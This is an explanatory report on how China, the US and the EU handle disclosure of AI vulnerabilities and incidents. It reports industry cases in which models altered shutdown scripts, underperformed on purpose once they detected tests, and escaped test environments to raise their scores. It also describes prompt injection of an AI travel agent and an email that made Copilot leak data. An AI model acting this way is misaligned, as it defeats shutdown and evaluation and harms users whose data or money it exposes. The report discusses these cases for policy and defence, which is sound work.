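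Someone who finds a flaw also may not publish its details if an operator is currently using the affected system. During major national events, they need the police ministry's approval to publish anything about it.

These rules do not ban security research. Article 4 forbids *illegally* collecting, selling or publishing vulnerability information, and The Hacker News keeps that word in its translation. The Record omits it, summarizing the article as making it illegal to "collect, sell, or publish" such information, which would outlaw security research.

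China's rules differ most from common practice abroad when a company is slow to fix a flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, normally gives a company 90 days and then publishes the flaw even if there is no fix. The threat of publication is the team's main way of getting slow companies to act. A Chinese researcher can't make that threat without the ministries' consent, so a company that never fixes its product can keep the flaw from its customers for a long time. MIIT can fine the company, but only if officials decide to pursue the case.

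### What may go abroad

A finder may not disclose an unpublished flaw to any overseas organisation or individual other than the product's provider. If the Chengdu researcher finds a flaw in an American company's AI model, she can tell that company directly, but not a foreign government, an emergency response centre abroad or a rival laboratory. The ban no longer applies once the flaw is lawfully public.

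Chinese companies find large numbers of flaws in foreign products. The AI developer Z.ai publishes a disclosure ledger that lists 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects and other software, and it rates 1,097 of them as high or critical in severity. It has made only 53 public, including flaws in the Linux kernel and Apple's Safari browser. Because Z.ai found these flaws but isn't the provider of the affected software, the regulations allow it to inform Apple and don't oblige it to inform MIIT.

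Most of the published entries shown on the ledger's front page have both an identification number from the international CVE system (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) and one from the China National Vulnerability Database (CNNVD), which is separate from MIIT's platform. Both catalogues therefore list these flaws, but the numbers don't show whether Z.ai told CNNVD before or after the maker had a fix.

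The ban could put Chinese exporters in conflict with EU law. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting to European authorities, often before a fix exists. Those authorities are overseas organisations other than the product's provider, but the Chinese regulations don't settle whether the ban covers a manufacturer's reports about its own products. If it does, the manufacturer would have to break one of the two laws. The manufacturer could argue that it doesn't, because the ban appears in an article on people and organisations that find and collect flaws.

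### Do intelligence agencies receive the reports?

SESEC notes that MIIT's platform passes each report to two other state bodies. One is a notification centre under the police ministry, and the other is CNCERT, the national emergency response centre, whose job is to warn people and help them recover from attacks. Neither is an intelligence agency, so it matters a good deal who receives the reports after that.

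The most detailed public research on this is *Sleight of Hand* (2023), by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. It traces CNCERT's partner organisations and concludes that an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, was among those with access to the reports. Introducing a podcast with Cary and Del Rosso, Lawfare wrote that the rules effectively help the state stockpile flaws for offensive operations.

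A more direct route is through CNNVD, one of several databases to which the regulations encourage finders to report. The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center runs CNNVD. It presents itself as a testing and certification body, but Western researchers identify it as part of the Ministry of State Security. In 2017 the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future found that CNNVD was usually quick to publish but unusually slow with some severe flaws, including ones that Chinese hackers were using. It inferred that intelligence officers were first checking whether the flaws were useful. In 2018 the company reported that CNNVD had since changed the publication dates of those entries.

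In 2022, Microsoft observed that Chinese groups were using more zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before the maker has a fix) and said that this probably reflected the 2021 reporting rules. The timing fits that explanation, but the groups may instead have become more skilled, and attackers can find or buy flaws without MIIT's help.

There is good evidence that intelligence bodies can see at least some reported flaws. The evidence that they have used flaws reported under the 2021 regulations is much weaker, because nobody outside the Chinese state has publicly traced a particular attack to a particular mandatory report. Such a link would be hard to prove even if intelligence bodies often used these flaws.

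The official case for central reporting is about protecting users, not espionage. *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Mok, 2021) states the aim as ensuring that providers patch flaws promptly, release information about them reasonably and help users take precautions. This case has some merit, because a single company doesn't know which power stations and banks use its software, whereas a central body can warn them all and press a slow supplier to act. But officials could do much of this with less technical detail, or by requiring reports only of flaws that attackers are already exploiting, as in the EU. A database of unpatched flaws is also an attractive target for thieves, whichever agency runs it.

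### What counts as a vulnerability in an AI model?

The 2021 regulations don't define "vulnerability". This rarely matters for ordinary software, because engineers mostly agree on what a security flaw looks like. It is less clear what counts as a flaw in an AI model, which consists largely of numbers adjusted during training and has no single faulty line of code when it misbehaves.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that poisoned training data and adversarial prompts look like vulnerabilities but don't meet the definition in CVE policy, which requires a weakness in a product that breaches security in a specific way. NVIDIA would give CVE numbers only to flaws in the software around a model. Consistent with this view, when a carefully written email was found in 2025 to make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a company's data, the CVE number was issued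 for the Copilot product, not the language model inside it.

NVIDIA's approach keeps the catalogue tidy, but it leaves flaws in the models themselves without a common name or number, which makes it harder for companies to warn one another. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) stresses instead that systems for sharing vulnerability information are designed for problems that a patch or a change of settings can fix, while attacks on how a model processes information often can't be fixed that way. Both companies sell products in this market, but a comparison of three kinds of flaw shows that Palo Alto Networks' technical point is sound.

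| | Ordinary software bug | Poisoned training data | Prompt that defeats safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | A mistake in the code | Someone planted examples that taught the model a harmful habit | The model can be talked out of its restrictions |
| Can others confirm it? | Usually, by repeating the same steps | With difficulty, since the model may act normally until it meets a trigger | Partly, since the same prompt may work only some of the time |
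| Who is usually harmed | The user | The user | Other people, because the user is the attacker |
| Usual remedy | Correct the code | Remove the data and retrain, or train the habit away | More training or filters, which a reworded prompt may get past |
| Two-day duty to report to MIIT | Yes | Arguable | Doubtful |
| Accepted by China's AI vulnerability database | Almost certainly | Unclear | Unclear |

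The travel agent's flaw falls between the first and third columns. The attacker uses words instead of code, but the result is an ordinary theft of the user's data, so a company would struggle to deny that this is a vulnerability in its app. A prompt that gets a chatbot to write something forbidden is less clearly a vulnerability. Chinese regulators may care a great deal about such a prompt, but they can already deal with it under the rules on illegal content.

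### China's AI vulnerability database

CNNVD started a separate National AI Vulnerability Database (AIVD) in April 2026, according to a September 2026 notice from the security company Venustech. Also in April, CNNVD warned of a surge in AI-related flaws over ten days in late March. Trivium China's *China's vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026) linked Beijing's worries to OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets AI agents act on a user's computer.

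*Chongqing Daily* reported that on 22 September, the organisers of a conference in Chongqing named the first companies that would provide technical support for the database. Venustech, one of them, says the work consists of assessing, reporting and verifying AI flaws, and helping with emergencies. Another, the security company 360, was chosen for finding and reporting AI flaws, according to 新浪财经's *360首批入选国家人工智能安全漏洞库优秀技术支撑单位* (2026).

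None of these announcements specifies which flaws the database covers. It almost certainly covers ordinary bugs in AI software, because CNNVD has catalogued software bugs for years and OpenClaw's flaws are such bugs. It may or may not cover poisoned data and prompts that defeat safeguards. The scope may be wider than software bugs, since a database for those alone would hardly need to be separate from CNNVD, but this is a guess.

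An industry alliance formed in July 2026 may produce clearer criteria. It aims to standardise how its members find, report, handle, disclose and share AI vulnerabilities, according to the technology site ITBear. If the members agree on what a model vulnerability is, the drafters of a disclosure law could use their definition.

A provider that reports a flaw only to AIVD hasn't met its two-day duty, because the database is not MIIT's platform. AIVD belongs to CNNVD, the part of the Chinese system with the best-documented links to the Ministry of State Security. Those links would give a foreign company good reason to hesitate if it were asked to send AIVD details of its models' weaknesses.

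### Patching an open-weight model

When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can fix a flaw for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and hope that people switch. Many won't hear about it, and others will have adapted the old version and would have to repeat that work. Phoenix reported that developers worldwide have built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen series. Each of those might have inherited a flaw in the original.

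How much a new version helps depends on who the flaw harms. If hidden text can make a model give away its user's card number, the user will want the fix and will install it once she knows about it. But if a prompt can make the model help with a crime, a patch does little about copies already downloaded, because a criminal will keep using the old one. He may not need the prompt anyway, since he can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards.

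Operators can sometimes protect themselves without changing the model, for example by filtering its inputs and outputs or requiring a person to approve an agent's payments. These measures often work faster than retraining, but each operator has to know about the problem to use them.

The 2021 regulations are least suited to model flaws that have no reliable remedy. They let a finder publish once the provider has a remedy, based on the assumption that there will be one. Under a strict reading, the rule would keep such a flaw secret from the thousands of operators who could at least have added a filter, unless the provider and the ministries agreed to early publication. A law written for AI could let developers warn operators about a flaw and suggest precautions while withholding the exact method of attack.

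### Wang's call for countries to coordinate

Wang said at the November briefing that no company, industry or country could solve AI safety alone. According to a Sina Finance news flash from that morning, he called for cooperation within a multilateral framework, including closer coordination on vulnerability notification, risk warning and response. He added that a Chinese AI model had recently helped deal with an international safety emergency, with good results, but he didn't name the model or the emergency.

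He used *tongbao* (通报) for "notification", which officials use for passing information between organisations. The word suggests governments or official bodies informing each other. That would be compatible with the 2021 regulations, because their ban on sharing abroad covers people and organisations that find or collect flaws and doesn't stop ministries from sharing what they know.

Direct sharing between companies is harder. A Chinese laboratory that finds a flaw in an American model can tell the American developer. But suppose it finds a new way to defeat the safeguards of its own model and suspects that the method also works on other developers' models, as such methods often do. It could test each foreign model and write to each developer about that developer's own product. It probably couldn't send the method to a shared international database, or to a group of laboratories that pool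 their findings, until the information was public. For AI safety, that kind of pooling would be among the most useful forms of sharing.

Warnings and help with incident response raise fewer legal problems. A general alert that criminals are hijacking AI travel agents through web pages doesn't have to reveal how the attack works. Wang's proposal could therefore start with warnings and leave technical details for later. Alternatively, China could exempt AI flaws from the ban.

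Distrust is a bigger obstacle to sharing than the wording of the ban. If a foreign government sends Beijing an unpatched flaw, Chinese intelligence officers may see it. Chinese officials have the same reason to be wary of Washington, since US agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own operations, under a formal review process. Both sides can share a flaw safely once a fix is widely in use, but by then the information is much less useful.

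### The US-China channel for AI incidents

The closest thing to Wang's proposal is an agreement China had already made with the United States. The two governments discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue within their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reported that economic officials discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving each other early warnings.

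Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. At the end of the visit, the two governments agreed to set up a regular AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on the site ChinaTechNews, compares the two official statements. They match closely, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese wrote "AI". The next round of talks was due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese text.

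The article's headline overstates what the governments had published by comparing the channel to a nuclear hotline. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described the channel on 10 November as a direct way for each side to alert the other to serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release.

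The agreement covers incidents, and a vulnerability that nobody has exploited doesn't obviously count as one. The channel therefore meets Wang's call for warnings better than his call for vulnerability notification. Each government can also share only what it knows. Chinese developers don't have to report near misses, so Beijing might have nothing to share about those.

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Their disagreement makes an early multilateral agreement of the kind Wang wants unlikely, though it needn't stop the two countries from warning each other. Disputes over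 AI chips and export controls also remained open, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was working or that the talks due in November had taken place.

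## What do China's safety standards and draft AI laws say about disclosure?

Several Chinese texts show what the duty Wang described could contain, but none makes it binding. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published guidance on AI risks in September 2026. MIIT has approved a voluntary standard on how companies should manage those risks. Three groups of scholars have also written complete draft AI laws. None is the government's bill, but two specify who must report an incident and how large the fine can be.

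### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September and is the third edition in three years. The committee wrote it under the CAC's guidance. It is official advice, so regulators can't fine a company just for ignoring it. But they can use it to judge a company's conduct, as the law scholar Wen Yuheng explained to the state broadcaster CCTV in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

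One of the framework's principles calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response that keeps AI under human control. Another calls for separate safety responsibilities for model developers, service providers and users. Section 5 gives separate practical guidance for developing models, building and deploying applications, running them, and using them. A company that trains a model and also runs a chatbot on it would have at least three sets of advice to follow.

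Section 4 covers governance more broadly and includes a "flexible, dynamic, and controllable" regulatory sandbox, which fits what Wang promised businesses in November. The framework also calls for stronger management of open-source and supply-chain safety, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

The first edition in this series, from 2024, already advised service providers to report safety incidents and vulnerabilities promptly to the competent authorities. Wang's sentence covers nearly the same reporting, so the new part would be making it a legal duty.

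### Which failures the framework treats as safety risks

The framework's list of risks helps clarify how broadly to read *anquan* (safety or security), a question Wang left unanswered. Like existing rules, the list covers data leaks and cyberattacks, but it also includes models that take system permissions without authorisation, deceive the people testing them, hide their abilities or refuse users' instructions.

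A boxed passage describes cases reported in the industry. After a user told them to shut down, some models altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others performed worse on purpose once they detected a test. Some broke out of their test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores.

The CAC's reporting measures do not require developers to report most such events if they cause no serious harm. An official text now treats these events as safety risks, so drafters would find it harder to argue that a "safety incident" means only a breach or an outage. They could still require companies to report such behaviour only when it does damage.

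The framework gives AI agents their own risk category and an appendix on managing them. It groups the risks under identity and permissions, reasoning and planning, tool use, and memory. Hijacking the first section's AI travel agent with hidden text on a hotel's web page would fall under at least two of these, because the text reaches the agent through a tool and diverts it from its task.

TC260 also takes a broader view of vulnerabilities than NVIDIA, which wants to reserve CVE numbers for flaws in the software around a model. The framework refers to attackers who exploit a model's own "defects and vulnerabilities", for example by hiding malicious instructions in its input. The passage doesn't define vulnerabilities, but an official who wanted companies to report model flaws could cite it.

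The framework notes that users can remove or weaken the safeguards on open models and that developers can't update every copy. It also criticises closed models, because outsiders struggle to check safety rules that one company designs alone. That is a fair argument for disclosure, since the developer of a closed model holds most of the evidence about how it fails.

### The industry standard for risk management

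The standard YD/T 7173-2026 sets requirements for how companies manage the risks of AI systems. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, wrote it with 22 universities, institutes and companies. MIIT approved it in July 2026, and it took effect on 1 November, two days before Wang spoke. The "T" in its number means that the standard is recommended, so companies may choose whether to follow it. It can become binding if, for example, a customer writes it into a contract or a regulation refers to it.

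Yicai's *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度* (2026) reports that the departments that develop or use an AI system analyse each risk they have identified and grade it as severe, high, medium or low. A small financial loss or some damage to an organisation's reputation is a low risk. A risk is severe if it could halt an organisation's key business, leak critical data, seriously damage property or destroy the organisation's reputation.

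In the standard, a "hidden danger" (隐患) is a risk that the company can't accept, and it can be major, moderate or general. The term is common in Chinese workplace safety, where it means a hazard that somebody has to remove before it causes an accident.

Suppose the travel company's tests show that its agent sometimes buys tickets nobody asked for. The company would grade the risk and decide whether it was acceptable. An unacceptable risk would be a hidden danger that the company had to deal with. The company would set out its findings in a risk assessment report and its remedies in a response report.

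Both reports appear to stay inside the company. Yicai describes them as part of a toolkit for companies' own use and doesn't mention any regulator or customer receiving them. The standard does require a channel for outside supervision and a model audit, which independently verifies how the system runs and what it produces. An auditor might therefore see the reports, but the travel company's customers wouldn't get a warning from the audit.

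The standard's checklist of risks comes closer to disclosure, because it includes failing to tell the people concerned what a model can do and what its limits are. A company that follows the standard would have to control that risk.

A future law could build on this work with little extra effort. Companies that follow the standard will already have a graded list of known risks, and the law could require them to report the severe ones to the authorities or to publish a summary. The grades would need adjusting first, because Yicai's examples are based on harm to organisations, and it isn't obvious how a company would use them to grade a chatbot that worsens a lonely user's despair.

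### Three draft laws by scholars

Chinese legal scholars often publish complete draft laws in the hope of influencing the official version. A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institute, published a model AI law in August 2023. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) is an English translation. The group had revised the model law to version 4.0 by September 2026.

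Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proposed a rival draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, in March of that year. They came from six universities and CAICT, the institute that later led work on the industry standard.

Zhejiang University released the newest draft on 24 September 2026. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026) reports that the university's law school and three research institutes issued it jointly. Cover News's *AI造成损害找不到责任方？* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the draft's 99 articles.

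The official bill is a separate project. Under the Standing Committee's 2026 plan, the responsible bodies are to research and draft it, with a review only if circumstances allow, according to Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026).

The table compares the drafts, using version 1.0 of the CASS model law unless otherwise noted. A "provider" is a company that offers an AI product or service, roughly what Wang called an operator.

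| | CASS model law (2023) | Scholars' draft (2024) | Zhejiang draft (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports an incident to the authorities | Provider | Developer and provider | Press accounts describe no such duty |
| Which incidents | Any "security incident" | Major ones, or any incident if the AI is "critical" | Not described |
| Deadline | None in hours or days | "Promptly" | Not described |
| Who else must hear of an incident | Users, and other companies in the supply chain | Nobody specified | Not described |
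| Known risks | Company keeps records for three years | Provider tells users; critical AI has extra duties | Open-source providers that give risk warnings face less liability |
| Vulnerabilities | Fix them and disclose them under existing rules | Check for them regularly | Not described |
| Free open-source AI | Reduced liability possible (version 2.0) | Excluded from the law | Included, with reduced liability |
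| Highest fine for a company | 50 million yuan or 4% of annual revenue | 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover | Not described |

The gaps in the last column may be due to incomplete press coverage. Neither Cover News nor Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026) mentions an article on reporting incidents, but a draft of 99 articles could easily contain one. Cover News concentrates on who pays for damage and where a person must make the final decision, while Red Star News concentrates on the theory behind the draft.

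### Who reports an incident

The CASS model law requires a developer that has an incident to deal with it and notify the providers of its AI. The providers must then inform their users and report to the authorities. The report covers how the incident happened and how far it spread, what the provider has done, what users can do to limit the damage, and how to contact the provider. A provider may skip the notice to users if it has effectively prevented harm, but the authorities can order it to send one.

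A provider that has an incident or finds a flaw must also tell the developer. The developer then works out whether the problem began in its own research and development. If it did, the developer must warn its other providers at once and suspend or withdraw the product until it has solved the problem.

If a fault in the model behind the travel agent causes it to buy unwanted flights, and four other travel companies use the same model, a report from the first company could protect the customers of the other four. Such reporting is probably the best idea in any of the drafts, because a regulator would seldom know which companies share a model. It works less well for open-weight models, since their developers often don't know who runs them.

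The reporting chain also has a gap before a model's release. If the model escapes from its test environment at that stage, the developer may have no provider to notify, and the article on incidents doesn't require the developer to tell the authorities itself. The authorities could summon the company and demand an explanation, but only after hearing about the escape some other way.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring both developers and providers to report to the authorities. Their draft is closer to Wang's sentence, which also names both. But neither their draft nor the article on incidents in the CASS model law defines an incident, so a developer could argue under either that an escape its engineers stopped in time was not an incident.

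The drafts also differ on who receives the reports. Version 1.0 of the CASS model law creates a National AI Office to lead AI regulation. Zhang and colleagues' draft leaves each ministry in charge of its own field, with a coordinating mechanism above them. Under that arrangement, a hospital's AI supplier might have to work out whether to report to the health ministry, the CAC or both. Companies have complained about duplicate compliance work, and scholars who spoke to Caixin said the Zhejiang draft tries to reduce it.

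### Which companies have the heaviest duties

Zhang and colleagues' draft law creates a category of "critical AI", because treating every chatbot like a frontier model would flood officials with reports. The category includes AI in critical information infrastructure, AI that strongly affects people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models (general models on which others build) above certain thresholds for computing power, size and use. The draft leaves the thresholds to later rules.

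Companies would report only major incidents involving ordinary AI, but every incident involving critical AI. They would also assess the safety of critical AI at least once a year, correct any problems and report to the authorities. The company would therefore not have to report the 8,000 yuan of unwanted flights unless the AI travel agent, or the model inside it, counted as critical. The CASS model law might require it to report even that one purchase, because the article on incidents sets no minimum.

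The Zhejiang draft sorts the tasks AI systems perform into three levels of impact and presumes a high impact where health, liberty, education, jobs or law enforcement are at stake. Regulators could not classify a system as high-impact based only on its size, its computing power or a single overall score. Sun Xiaoxia, who leads one of the institutes behind the draft, told Red Star News that the danger lies in a mismatch between what a system can do, how reliable its judgement is and what people ask it to do.

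Sun's approach makes sense for a small diagnostic model in a hospital, which can do great harm without much computing power. It is less helpful for a powerful model still in the laboratory with no task yet. If disclosure duties depended on impact levels, they might not apply to the most capable systems at the stage when only the developers can see what those systems do. Sun also acknowledges that the team does not yet know how to test whether a system's judgement is mature enough.

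Li Xueyao, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, warned against a "superstition" about classification and called for a restrained law focused on regulation, according to Cover News. A reporting duty would still need some kind of threshold for what must be reported.

### Telling users about risks

The 2024 draft has the clearest duty to disclose risks. Every provider would have to tell its users about a product's limits, its potential risks and how it might affect their rights. Developers and providers of critical AI would also have to keep monitoring for risks and promptly tell users about any they found. For example, a travel company whose agent sometimes buys unwanted tickets would have to warn its customers about this. If the agent counted as critical, the company would also have to warn them about problems it discovered after launch.

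The drafters explained their choices in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a set of short essays by Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues in a university journal. They use *pilu* (disclose) for risks and *baogao* (报告, report) for major incidents. Wang made a similar distinction two years later, which makes it more likely that he chose his verbs deliberately.

The CASS model law relies more on records. Companies must record how they identified, assessed and managed risks and keep those records for at least three years. Developers must share theirs with providers, subject to trade secret protections. Before people use a product, its provider must explain its purpose and how it works in basic terms, but the list of what to explain doesn't include known risks. Foundation model developers must set up a supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders and publish a yearly social responsibility report, which could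 describe safety problems in detail or hardly mention them.

The Zhejiang draft gives companies a financial reason to disclose risks and defects. An open-source provider that has documented its model and warned of its risks would generally not share liability for damage caused by others who build on the model, unless the provider deliberately hid a major defect. Providers and deployers of high-impact systems would also have to buy liability insurance, and insurers would presumably ask about known faults before setting a price. These incentives may produce better warnings than a vague legal duty would, but they don't give regulators a record of incidents.

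### Vulnerabilities and open-source models

Judging by their published articles and press accounts, none of the three drafts creates a new channel for reporting AI vulnerabilities to the state. The CASS model law tells companies to fix flaws promptly and disclose them appropriately "in accordance with the relevant regulations", and encourages outsiders to inform the company. In practice that means the 2021 regulations, which set a two-day deadline and don't clearly apply to AI models. Zhang and colleagues require regular checks of open-source frameworks, basic software and hardware, and the environments in which AI runs. That list doesn't clearly include prompts that defeat a model's safeguards.

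Wang went further and spoke of reporting vulnerabilities as well as incidents. If he meant flaws in AI models, officials will have to write that part of the law largely from scratch.

The drafts differ most sharply on open-source AI. Zhang and colleagues exclude free and open-source AI from their law. One of the drafters, Han Xuzhi, argues in the essays by Yang and colleagues that the provider of an open model can hardly control what others do with it, and that extra duties would damage the open-source community. This lack of control is a good reason to limit a provider's liability for other people's misuse, but a weaker reason to free the provider from reporting a dangerous flaw it has found in its own model.

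The exclusion would matter a lot in China, where leading developers release many of their models openly. A company that ran a paid service on such a model would presumably still have to report its own incidents, but the developer, which understands the model best, might have no duty at all. The Zhejiang draft's approach seems better for safety because it keeps open-source providers within the law and makes their protection depend on documentation and warnings.

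### Penalties for keeping quiet

The two older drafts have almost the same scale of penalties. A company that breaks the rules first gets a warning and an order to correct the problem, and loses any illegal income. If it refuses, the authorities can fine it up to 1 million yuan and the managers responsible between 10,000 and 100,000. Fines reach the levels in the table only in serious cases. A company with annual revenue of 2 billion yuan could then pay 80 million yuan under the CASS model law and 100 million under the 2024 draft, compared with a maximum of 10 million under the Cybersecurity Law. The 2024 draft would also let the authorities ban managers from senior posts for a time.

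The general penalties in the CASS model law cover Articles 34 to 51. They apply to the duty to fix flaws, in Article 34, but not to the duty to disclose vulnerabilities, in Article 33. A company that ignored the disclosure duty would still face the fines in existing vulnerability rules.

The possible penalties would also affect whether companies report. Under the CASS model law, when the authorities set a fine, they must consider whether the company notified them, which encourages disclosure. But the law would also require permits for certain high-risk AI, and the authorities could suspend the permit of a company that has broken the law and then has a major incident or repeated incidents. A company in that position has a strong reason not to report its next incident. The 2024 draft offers lighter penalties to companies that run an effective compliance system, cooperate with investigators,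 correct their mistakes and accept punishment, but it doesn't specifically reward a company for coming forward first.

### What the official bill may leave out

Cover News reported that the Zhejiang team met the NDRC's AI law task force on 10 July 2026 to exchange ideas. Nothing public shows which ideas, if any, the task force adopted.

Zheng Zhifeng, another drafter of the 2024 text, wrote in the essays by Yang and colleagues that the real AI law would probably be "coarse rather than fine" and leave many matters for later. The 2024 draft itself leaves the details of incident reporting to later regulations. It requires companies to report major incidents "in accordance with regulations", and requires ministries to write those regulations and grade incidents by harm and scale.

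An official bill on the same pattern would require companies to report AI incidents without specifying which incidents or how quickly. Companies could then wait a long time for those details. China passed the Cybersecurity Law, which included a general duty to report incidents, in 2016, and the CAC issued the measures that set today's four-hour deadline almost nine years later.

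## What does the European Union require?

EU law already contains many of the details that Wang left open. As of July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Three EU duties matter most to AI companies:

- Article 73 of the AI Act covers AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring. It will have little practical effect before December 2027.
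- Article 55 of the same Act covers the most capable general-purpose models. It has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce it since August 2026.
- The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

### What counts as a serious incident

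The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for hiring, marking exams, scoring credit, identifying people by their faces and running power or water supplies, as well as safety components in products such as lifts and toys. The list does not include booking flights, so Article 73 does not cover the AI travel agent from the first section, even if it wastes a lot of its customers' money.

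The company that develops a system or sells it under its own name is the "provider", and an organisation that uses the system is the "deployer". Providers must report serious incidents. The definition appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law. It covers any incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

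- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how officials would apply these terms. Harm to health is serious if, for example, it puts someone in hospital or causes a psychological illness that stops them from living normally. Damaged property must be unusable for its purpose, and the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price. A breach of fundamental rights counts only if it is significant and on a large scale, as when a recruitment system excludes women.

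The infrastructure threshold is especially high. The draft's examples of irreversible disruption include a substation that would take years to replace and patient records that nobody can reconstruct. If an AI system blacked out a city for a day, the blackout would probably not qualify as an infrastructure incident, but the provider would still have to report any deaths it caused.

The AI must also have caused the harm. Under the draft, this means that the harm would not have happened, or probably would not have happened, without the incident. The cause can be indirect, for instance if an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on the result. The Commission's example is odd, because much medical imaging software is legally a medical device, and Article 73 leaves injuries from such devices to the medical device rules. The draft excludes harm that results from users' unexpected errors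 or from misuse that the provider couldn't reasonably foresee.

### Deadlines and investigations under Article 73

The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused, or is reasonably likely to have caused, the incident. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects that its system caused the death. The European Commission's *Article 73*, the official text as amended in 2026, also sets final deadlines for reporting.

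| Type of serious incident | Latest time to report after becoming aware |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| "Widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests in several member states | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A provider that doesn't have all the facts can file an incomplete report and finish it later. The report normally goes to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks product safety, in the country where the incident happened. Since the 2026 amendments, a company that built both the system and the general-purpose model inside it reports instead to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. National authorities still oversee some systems, including those in critical infrastructure.

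Suppose a Dutch company launches a hiring tool in 2028, and a Spanish retailer that uses it discovers that the tool has been rejecting thousands of applicants with Moroccan surnames. The retailer must tell the company immediately, which the draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours. If the company doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the retailer takes over the company's reporting duties.

Under the Act, the 15 days run from when the provider or, "where applicable", the deployer becomes aware. To be safe, the Dutch company would count from the retailer's discovery and report to the Spanish authority by 16 March. If the tool was doing the same thing in three countries at once, the incident could be a widespread infringement, which would shorten the limit to two days.

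The Spanish authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must also notify the Commission and the public bodies that protect fundamental rights. Meanwhile, the company must investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem.

The company may not carry out an investigation that changes the system in a way that could obscure the cause until it has told the authority. The draft guidance gives software updates and altered log files as examples. This rule preserves evidence but could delay an urgent repair. The delay should be short, since the company has to inform the authority but not wait for permission.

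### When Article 73 starts to matter

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed purposes such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

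The amendments don't explicitly postpone Article 73, which is in a different chapter of the Act from the articles they do postpone, so it formally took effect on 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the article that determines which systems are high-risk. The most sensible reading is that no provider has to report under Article 73 before December 2027.

The Act will apply to high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. If the Dutch company had launched its hiring tool in November 2027 and never changed the design significantly, it might never have to report the tool's failures. Companies update AI products often, so they will probably argue with regulators about which changes are significant.

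The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of certain listed duties. These include a deployer's duty to pass on news of an incident, but not a provider's duty to report one under Article 73. The penalty for a provider that fails to report therefore depends largely on national law, although an authority could punish it for lacking the reporting procedures that the Act requires. The AI Office, however, can fine providers of the systems it supervises up to the same ceiling for any breach.

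### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 applies to general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can add others. A Chinese company that offers such a model in the EU has the same duties as any other developer, even if it releases the model openly. By contrast, the 2024 draft law by Chinese scholars would exempt free and open-source AI.

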